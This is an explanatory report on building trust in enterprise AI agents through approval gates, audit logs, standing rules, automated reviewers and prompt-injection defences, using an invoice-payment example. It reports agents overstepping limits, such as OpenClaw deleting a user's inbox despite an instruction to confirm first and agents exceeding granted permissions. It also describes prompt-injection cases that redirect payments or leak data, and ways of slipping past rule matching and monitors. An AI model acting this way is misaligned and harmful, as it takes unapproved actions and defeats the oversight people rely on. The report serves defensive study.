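# Building trust in enterprise AI agents: human approval, audit trails, repeatable outcomes and prompt-injection defences

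## Agents in organisations and the four steps meant to earn trust

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, with some freedom to choose its steps. A language model on its own only produces text. The tools are other programs, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system, that let the model's output change things in the world. Companies use agents to write software, maintain IT systems and manage internal knowledge, and some let them do clerical work that involves customers' data or the company's money.

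Organisations that give an agent this kind of access mainly rely on four steps before they trust it. People approve its actions, and the organisation records what it did. Some parts of the process run as fixed program code, so that the same case gets the same result each time. Defences limit the harm from prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an agent to process supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice as it arrives by email, matches it to a purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and prepares the payment. Once a month it sends summary totals to an outside auditor. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude model might handle a similar task, filing the receipts from a business trip. A hotel charge exceeds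 the nightly cap, the submission fails, and the agent stops to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before it tries again.

### Inside the loop

Engineers usually split an agent into the model and the harness. The harness is ordinary code around the model that passes it information, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the record. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails the model operates under, and counts the tools and the environment as separate components.

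Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An invoice agent could run the same way. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a note on permissions, the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model then returns either a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for an outside operation such as looking up purchase order 4471. The harness performs the lookup, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model, which may then request a second lookup or draft a payment. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of calls.

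An agent's model does not make payments itself. It outputs text describing a payment, and the harness, which *SkVM* (2026) describes as sitting between the model and the operating environment, either turns that text into a payment or doesn't. Much of an organisation's control over an agent follows from this arrangement, because approval prompts, spending limits and log entries can all be added at the harness, whatever the model outputs. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists permissions, validation, stopping conditions and replay among the harness's functions, along with retries and budgets.

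The prompt grows with every call, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so harnesses compress the history when it gets too long. The harness described in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks for this after every tool result. By the sixtieth invoice of the day, the agent may be working from a summary of the first forty. Developers also revise harnesses far more often than they retrain models, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools exist, how the program manages the model's context and when the loop stops, even if the model stays the same. If a company tested its invoice agent in March and installed a new harness in April, its tests did not cover the system it now runs.

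### The Model Context Protocol

Every tool needs a connection to the harness. Developers used to write a separate one for each data source, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* offered a single open standard instead. Anthropic has since given the protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though downloads are only a loose measure of use.

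Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application that contains the harness. It creates clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server, and the servers offer tools. The invoice agent's host might run one client for a mailbox server, one for a purchase-order server and one for a payments server. A server publishes each tool's name and input schema, usually with a description, and the client calls the tool by sending its name and the arguments. Servers get only the information they need, and the full conversation stays with the host. The payments server would therefore receive an amount and a payee, but not the email they came from. This keeps data separate, as intended, but it also means the payments server can't check whether the payment made sense.

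The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves much of the work on safety to whoever builds the host. Its rules on tools recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that clients log calls for audit. They also mandate no particular way of involving the user, so one MCP-based invoice agent might stop for approval at every payment and another at none. A harness's own protection may not cover the tools that a user adds. Codex has a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks a command can reach, but Bolin explains that it covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

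### How this differs from ordinary business software

Accounts software matched invoices to purchase orders long before language models existed. A programmer specified in advance that the software should compare the supplier, quantities and total, pay if they agreed, and otherwise put the invoice in a queue for a clerk. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) contrasts traditional software, which gives the same output for the same input, with agents. An agent observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result, and two runs of the same task can diverge. A conventional program may halt with an error at the step that broke, whereas an agent that misreads an instruction at the start can carry the mistake through dozens of later steps and finish with no outward sign of trouble.

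The main reason to use an agent anyway is to handle invoices that don't fit the rules programmers wrote. For example, a supplier might write in an email that three of the twelve chairs arrived broken and the attached total should be reduced accordingly. An agent can read the sentence, look up the delivery note and adjust the payment, though it can also get all of this wrong. Schluntz and Zhang, in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, distinguish agents, in which the model directs its own steps, from workflows, in which code fixes the sequence and a model fills in some of the steps. They recommend the simplest arrangement that does the job, which might mean using no agent at all.

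### What it means to trust an agent

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that work on AI agents still cites, starts by observing that people often rely on automation inappropriately. When a system is too complex to understand fully, trust guides how much they rely on it, and they can trust it too much or too little. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies these ideas to lawyers' use of AI, measures reliance with two rates: how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch wrong output. A clerk who approves every payment scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The paper also adopts Lee and See's idea that trust should attach to particular functions of a system. An agent may be excellent at reading invoices and poor at spotting duplicates, so a single level of trust would be wrong for at least one of those tasks.

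In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that trust requires risk, since a person who stands to lose nothing has no need of it. They also insist that anyone who talks about trusting an AI system must state the contract, the behaviour they expect the system to keep to. They call trust warranted when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted when it comes from something else, as it can with a polished interface.

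The evidence needed to trust an agent also depends on how people rely on it. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, consider a single code change written by an agent. If a developer reads it before accepting it, the change mainly needs to be correct and fit the surrounding code. If the agent commits the same change unread, it matters more how severe a failure would be, how easily someone would detect it and how easily the system could recover. Their framework is conceptual and they offer no supporting experiment, but the point also applies to invoices. A drafted payment and a sent payment can need different evidence even when the amounts are identical. V and colleagues add that people further downstream rely on an agent they never deal with, as the outside auditor does when using the monthly totals.

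Trust in an agent can therefore be defined as justified reliance on it for a named kind of action at a stated level of risk. "We trust the invoice agent" doesn't meet this definition because it specifies neither the action nor the risk. "We let it match invoices under €500 to existing purchase orders, because it got 1,990 of the last 2,000 right and a wrong match shows up at month-end" does, or at least gives a sceptical finance director specific claims to dispute.

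### Four steps, and a way for each to go wrong

Human approval should ensure that a person judges an agent's proposal before the agent takes an action that is hard to reverse. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) lists payments among the operations that a safe agent holds back for confirmation. This safeguard fails if a clerk who has approved 180 sound payments since Monday also approves the next one, for an invoice that the company already paid in April.

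An audit trail should let someone who was not there establish what the agent did, under whose authority and whether it kept to policy. If the agent logs in with a clerk's credentials, an auditor checking who released a payment will find the clerk's name in the record, even if the clerk was on holiday that week. This confusion seems widespread. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, reported that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent activity from human activity (*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026).

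Repeatable outcomes should mean that an agent treats similar invoices the same way every time. Without this, the agent might pay an invoice on Monday that is 2% over its purchase order, then send one with the same discrepancy to a clerk on Tuesday. Either decision may be defensible, but together they mean the company has no consistent policy for such invoices.

Prompt-injection defences should keep hostile text that an agent reads from steering its actions, or limit the damage when it does. For example, an attacker might send an invoice with a line of white text on a white page, instructing any system that reads it to replace the supplier's bank account number with another. The model receives this line with the rest of the invoice, although a clerk looking at the page can't see it.

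### Use and reported incidents in 2026

McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), collected answers from 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenues of more than $1 billion, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures include organisations scaling agents in just one function, and the shares for individual functions are lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts IT highest at 12% of respondents, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%.

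The most quoted figures on AI agent incidents come from two Cloud Security Alliance surveys, and vendors paid for both. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) draws on an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, financed the project and helped write the questionnaire. In its April announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that 65% of respondents had seen at least one agent-related incident in the previous twelve months, and that 82% had discovered agents they did not know were running. It also gave figures of 61% for data exposure, 43% for operational disruption and 35% for financial losses. The Paypers, a trade news site, makes clear that these three figures are shares of the organisations that had an incident, so about 23% of all respondents reported financial losses.

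Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a slightly older survey, which drew 445 responses from IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, another seller of agent security, paid for the survey and co-wrote the questions. Of the respondents, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and only 8% said their agents never do so. The announcement doesn't explain how the other 39% answered. They presumably didn't know or chose some answer in between, yet Zenity's chief executive described violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations".

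Both sponsors stand to gain from alarm, and neither announcement defines an incident. A firm with 3,000 agents and one mishap counts the same as a firm whose only agent fails every day. The surveys make it likely that trouble with agents is common, but they cannot give a failure rate per agent or per payment, which the accounts department would want. The difference between 47% and 65% doesn't establish a trend, because the samples and sponsors differ.

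In the January survey, 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review the riskier ones, 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run their agents fully autonomously. When an agent exceeds its scope, the most common control is human approval, which 38% require, while 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically.

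## Human approval before an action

Software implements human approval with an approval gate, a point where the harness stops and carries out an action only after a person approves it. A gate can work correctly as code and still fail to protect anyone, because the person approving actions may miss important details or may no longer be checking each action.

### From proposal to decision

Suppose the invoice agent has matched an invoice from a furniture supplier and now proposes to pay it. The model outputs a call to the payment tool with the payee's account, the invoice number and the amount, €4,180. The harness checks the call against its rules, finds that payments need a person's approval, and holds the call. It saves the prompt so far, the pending call and the point where the loop stopped. Because this state is saved, the clerk can approve or reject the payment in ten seconds or the next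 morning.

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), finds that the large agent platforms use much the same design. The agent pauses before a consequential action, the system shows a person structured information about it, and the run resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets the person approve, edit or reject the action. If the clerk approves the payment, the harness runs the saved call. If the clerk cuts the amount to €3,760 because a chair is missing, the harness runs the edited call and should pass the new amount back to the model, or later steps will still use the old one. If the clerk rejects the payment, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, and the agent's loop continues.

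After a person refuses an action, the model may try another route to the same goal. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) refused several requests from Codex. It eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether it was still within the limits they had set. Salerno and colleagues argue that tools should let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a clerk who rejects a payment to an unfamiliar account may mean that the amount is wrong, or that nobody should pay the supplier until someone has phoned them. With only a "deny" button, the clerk can't specify which.

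Saved requests can also become outdated. If a buyer cancels the purchase order overnight, the clerk's approval the next morning is based on facts that are no longer true, so the harness should repeat its checks before it resumes.

### Which actions get a gate

If a person had to approve every tool call, the agent would be slower than the clerk it was meant to help. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. In their design, standing rules block forbidden actions and allow low-risk ones, and the rest go to a person for approval.

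The invoice agent changes nothing when it looks up a purchase order, and a clerk can delete a bad draft payment. A sent payment is hard to recover, and the damage grows with the amount. A change to a supplier's stored bank details is harder to classify. Anyone can restore the old account number in seconds, but every payment made before then goes to the wrong account, so in practice how reversible the change is depends on how quickly the company notices it. The monthly email to the auditor involves no money, but the company can't undo the disclosure once the auditor has read it.

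Singapore's governance framework for agents, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversibility, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. Outlier behaviour is a useful trigger because it depends on context as well as the type of action. For example, one €900 payment to a supplier may be routine, but a fifth on the same day would be unusual.

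Software practitioners already do something like this by instinct. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator rights. Interviewees also considered whether backups would let them recover. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts state whether the user can undo an action and how, which few people can work out from the text of a command.

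How finely to sort the actions is a matter of judgement. Huang and Zhou offer a design pattern but no measurements that would settle it. A coarse category such as "all payments" sends the clerk too many harmless requests. A finer rule might cover only payments above €500 to suppliers added in the last 90 days, but someone has to maintain it, and an error in it can let a bad payment through without approval.

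### Why an instruction to ask first is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her inbox without asking. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

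Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. The same instruction failed on the full inbox because it was too large, and Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", which arise when a harness summarises a long history. Her instruction was a sentence in the prompt, and a summary can leave such a sentence out. A short trial would probably never reveal this, since compaction starts only once the history is long. An invoice agent told to ask before paying more than €1,000 could likewise follow that instruction throughout a ten-invoice test and lose it on its first busy day.

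Other users have reported similar experiences. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of the reports, the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 cases, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's context (some reports fall under both). Better models may ignore fewer instructions, but Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't fix the loss of instructions from context.

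With an approval gate on the mail tool's delete function, the harness would have held the first deletion until Yue answered, no matter what the model's prompt contained by then. Bengio and colleagues similarly want developers to build stop buttons and overrides outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them.

### Tying the approval to what runs

A clerk who approves €4,180 to an account ending in 2291 has approved only that payment. If the harness records only that the clerk approved "the payment" and lets the model issue the call again, the second call may carry a different amount or account. It is safer for the harness to save the exact tool and arguments, show the clerk those values instead of the model's description, run only the saved call, and ask again if anything changes. The approval should also expire after one use, or the agent could pay the same invoice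 twice. Even so, *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) showed that what a coding tool runs can go beyond what a person approved, with no attacker involved.

An exact match doesn't help when the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice agent. The agent is reconciling supplier invoices, and the user has said that the outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing an attacker's instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name raises no suspicion, so a careful clerk who checks every argument will still approve sending the auditor data that the user ruled out.

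Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. To catch a cumulative one, the reviewer has to know where the file came from and remember what the user originally said.

### The Consent Ledger experiment

Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that presents those two facts to the reviewer. It quotes the user's original restriction word for word. Below that, it shows the file's history beside the exact transfer awaiting approval. A short statement above the buttons connects the two: the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. The statement links to the events that support it and leaves the reviewer to judge whether the transfer is a violation.

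To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, 960 in all, on tasks in email, cloud documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The first interface was a plain prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, and the third added the original authorisation and a complete log in time order. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log in a different arrangement, so comparing the third and fourth isolates the effect of the arrangement.

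| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People with the plain prompt approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Showing reviewers the evidence in a log brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, which was most of the improvement. The further drop to 24.2% with the ledger is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 percentage points after adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may well be better than the log, but 20 people per interface are too few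 to establish this, and the analyses were exploratory.

The ledger did not reduce unsafe approvals when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the ledger. The paper suggests that one sentence may be too compressed to convey a route through several files.

Better evidence takes longer to read. If the invoice agent produces 400 approval requests a day, the median times imply about 1.8 hours of a clerk's day with the plain prompt and 3.7 hours with the ledger. (Medians understate the total if some decisions take much longer than the rest, as they usually do.)

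Suppose also that 4 of the 400 requests are bad, and that the rates in the experiment carry over. Each day, the clerk would let through about two bad requests with the plain prompt and one with the ledger, and would wrongly refuse about 33 good requests with the plain prompt and 56 with the ledger. Catching each extra bad payment would therefore take more than an hour and a half of reading and cause about 19 unnecessary refusals. That could be well worth it for large transfers but unreasonable for stationery.

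These rates probably won't carry over to everyday work, though. The volunteers worked for about 20 minutes and saw a violation in every second request, whereas a clerk may go weeks without seeing one. Hossain and colleagues expect that when violations are rare, the main risk will become habituation, in which people attend less to a familiar prompt.

### Testing the monitor behind the screen

Participants in the experiment saw correct statements about each file. In real use, software has to produce those statements, and a violation it misses never reaches the reviewer. The ledger's monitor records the tool calls that run and ignores the agent's own account of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as derived from all of its inputs and their sources. This form of provenance tracking is also a defence in its own right. The monitor then compares the pending action with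 the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation, or unknown if the evidence is incomplete.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers. On 120 checkpoints where the next action would break the policy, it flagged 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It also raised 5 false alarms on 120 harmless checkpoints. They then ran two agents and let the monitor block every action it flagged as a violation or marked "unknown". With blocking, the number of malicious runs with unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

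These are strong results, but they depend on the monitor seeing everything. When the researchers withheld some of the event records, the share of cumulative violations the monitor detected fell from 86.2% to 63.8%, and blocking all the unknowns cut the share of legitimate runs completed to 76.7%. Attacks adapted to the monitor reduced detection to 75.0%. Both agents used small models of about 8 billion parameters, so the rate at which they attempted harmful actions may be a poor guide to how the agents companies buy would behave.

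The monitor prevented most of the harm with no human input, so sending every request to a clerk is hard to justify. Hossain and colleagues propose that software handle the cases it can decide and pass the rest to people, pointing out what evidence is missing. They also warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers more than no summary would, and they have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice the error.

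### Fatigue and prompts that reveal little

Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of problems that arose outside a study, and user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes called "YOLO mode", often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information. One prompt was for permission to run python3 setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. Another showed a one-word replacement in a file as a dense line of shell commands, with an option never to ask again about that type of edit.

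Failures in the harness contributed to 218 reports and errors by the model to 168, so it would be unfair to blame careless users for most of this. Many reports were counted under more than one cause. Public reports over-represent disasters, so they can't show how often approval fails, but they are better evidence of how bad failures get. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks involved harm that no one could fully reverse.

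Salerno and colleagues found the same fatigue among people who had not necessarily suffered a disaster. Of the 107 respondents to their permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Another worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Deadlines also made people less careful. The respondents were volunteers recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern, which also fits older research on security warnings.

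Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't show approval fatigue, where people tire of checking requests, because most of the requests may have been fine. A fall in the share of bad requests that people refuse would show it. For the same reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past clicks. A clerk who has pressed "allow" 200 times may have been tired, so the clicks shouldn't be treated as a settled preference. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce approval fatigue deliberately.

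One remedy is to make more actions reversible, so that people need to be asked less often. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. It asks the user beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because that can't be undone. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

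An accounts department could use the same approach. The agent would draft payments all day, and a clerk would review them in one batch at four o'clock, when five payments to the same supplier would appear next to each other. The email to the auditor would still need separate approval.

### Whether agents push people out of oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the work of approving gradually makes people worse at it. If so, shorter queues and clearer screens may not be enough. The paper starts with automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which the EU AI Act already expects the overseers of high-risk systems to watch for. It combines this with the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does, the less its operators practise and the less prepared they are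 for the rare failures when they have to step in.

People who only approve an agent's work may lose the knowledge they need to check it. A clerk who used to match invoices by hand knows that a certain supplier always bills in round hundreds, but may forget this after two years of approving an agent's matches. A new colleague never had the chance to learn it. Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals can create a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the model on them, approvals from tired reviewers reward confident summaries that are easy to approve, and those summaries make the next reviewer less careful.

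The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from related settings. That evidence includes measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, research on other kinds of automation, and developers' accounts of their own boredom. None of it measures how large the effect is on someone who approves payments for a year. Some evidence also points the other way. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which looks more like a change in how people supervise than a loss of interest.

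Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by pointing out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often several steps into a plan. They also argue that better logs and explanations won't solve the problem because a tired reader won't use them well. The ledger experiment gives each side a little support. Better evidence reduced unsafe approvals but roughly doubled reading time, and the experiment did not test people who had already spent hours approving requests.

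The paper's remedies come mostly from research on other automated systems, and it does not test them on people who supervise agents. Some deliberately slow approval down. For example, a clerk might record a view of an invoice before seeing the agent's recommendation, which prevents the recommendation from anchoring the clerk's judgement but means doing part of the work twice. Others protect skill and attention through breaks, rotation and regular practice without the agent. The paper also recommends that the person who approves an action should not benefit from it, which accountants call separation of duties. A target for invoices cleared per hour would undermine that separation by giving the clerk a reason to approve.

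The most useful proposal for an accounts department may be to plant errors. A manager adds a few known bad invoices to the queue and counts how many the clerk refuses. This lets the company estimate the catch rate directly, which it can't do from an approval log, and a run of misses can prompt a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data against the staff it was supposed to help.

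Friction and monitoring are practical only if there are few requests to review. At 400 requests a day, even one extra question per request would add hours to a task that already takes half the working day with the ledger. If standing rules or an automated reviewer (a model that decides in a person's place) could safely settle 360 of them, the clerk could spend five and a half minutes on each of the other 40 in the same 3.7 hours.

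## Replacing repeated approvals with standing rules and automated review

Standing rules allow or block types of action in advance, while an automated reviewer judges each action as it comes up. Both have been measured mostly on coding agents, so the results apply only partly to invoice processing.

### How allow, ask and deny rules work

In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching tool call run without approval, an ask rule holds it for a person's approval, and a deny rule blocks it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. A specific rule gets no priority over a general one, so a company that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service can't allow just the command that lists files.

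Suppose the invoice agent had one rule denying payments to foreign accounts and another allowing payments to a particular supplier in Denmark. Under the same scheme, the harness would block payments to the supplier until someone narrowed the first rule. Giving deny rules priority prevents a careless allow rule from weakening them, but every exception makes them harder to maintain. Because the harness applies the rules, they still apply when the agent loses context, unlike Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent.

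Vendors, administrators and users can all write rules. Anthropic supplies a list of read-only commands that normally run without approval, and its *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that no mode approves automatically, such as deleting critical directories. Administrators can distribute managed settings that users can't override, and a deny rule in anyone's settings overrides an allow rule in anyone else's. Claude Code also reads rules included in a software project. It applies the project's deny and ask rules at once, but ignores its allow rules until the user confirms that they trust the folder. Otherwise, anyone who shared code could give an agent permissions on someone else's computer.

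Rules for shell commands match the text of the command, so an agent can bypass them by accident. For example, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary. A payment tool with separate fields for payee and amount is less prone to this problem. But Claude Code's rules can only compare a field with an exact value or a wildcard pattern, so to hold payments above €500, an administrator would have to write a hook, a small program that inspects each call before it runs.

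Users also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June. Many of these rules permit any command or are nearly as broad, such as a rule that allows every Python program.

### Rules about consequences

A finance director who wants to limit an agent's spending may not know which of its tools can spend money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) presents a prototype in which people write rules about consequences, such as "spend money" or "delete something", and software works out which tools each rule covers.

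The prototype sits between the agent and an MCP server. When it discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and input schema and labels what the tool does, how sensitive its data is and whether it affects anything outside the user's environment. A tool that fetches bank statements would be labelled as both reading and access to financial data. The prototype stores the labels and applies the matching rules whenever the agent calls the tool. If several rules match, the most restrictive one applies. If no rule matches or the model has little confidence in its labels, the prototype asks the user.

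Yan tested this mapper against labels from three human annotators. On 100 tools it had not seen before, it matched their exact set of action labels for 69.0%, the main action for 90.0%, data sensitivity for 77.8% and outside effects for 86.9%. Yan had chosen many of the tools because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, so these figures may understate the mapper's accuracy on ordinary ones. Simpler methods did worse. On all 120 tools, including 20 used to refine the mapper's instructions, keyword matching got the action labels exactly right for 43.3%, against 72.5% for the mapper.

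The errors matter most when someone relies on a firm prohibition. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed share only to 11%, because the mapper assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. The mapper also labels each tool once, not each call, so it can't distinguish routine from dangerous uses of a general-purpose tool. Yan did not test it on deliberately misleading descriptions and concludes that it can't serve as a security boundary on its own.

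An accounts department whose agent has fifteen tools could avoid much of this by having a person check the labels once. If the agent kept getting new tools, the mapper would be more useful, but its errors would be harder to notice.

### How an automated reviewer decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated reviewer. It became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made it the built-in default on every plan.

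Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process. The harness applies the standing rules first, but suspends allow rules broad enough to let any code run. Read-only tools run without review, as do edits to project files, which developers can usually inspect and undo. The automated reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

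The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic found that including the explanations and results also made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions.

This design would suit an invoice agent less well. The agent gets the supplier's bank account number from a tool, not from the clerk, so a reviewer that can't see tool results can't tell whether the number came from the supplier database or from a fraudulent invoice. Anthropic acknowledges this loss of provenance and accepts it in exchange for resistance to prompt injection. A payment system would need another check, such as code that compares the payee's account number with the one in the supplier database.

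Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model quickly decides whether to block the action, leaning towards blocking. It reasons through the case at greater length only if it decides to block, and this second stage clears most of the false alarms. The criteria are written in ordinary language. Anthropic's configuration guide divides them into hard prohibitions, which nothing can override, and soft ones, which can be overridden by a listed exception or a user's request for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" is too general to do so.

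A company can add its own criteria for the automated reviewer, but a developer's personal exception can override the company's soft prohibitions. Anything that must never happen therefore belongs in a managed deny rule, which the harness checks before the action reaches the reviewer. If an administrator writes a new list of prohibitions without including the marker for the defaults, the new list replaces the built-in ones.

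When an action is blocked, the agent first receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the harness hands approval back to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. People can also write an ask rule for a particular action, which makes the harness prompt them regardless of what the reviewer would have decided.

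OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reviews fewer actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in April. Codex works freely inside its sandbox, and a separate agent judges requests to go beyond it. OpenAI says this reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation.

### How often reviewers are wrong

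Anthropic's March 2026 figures come from its own staff's use of Claude Code. The automated reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

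For its August announcement, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, which they might have guarded more carefully.

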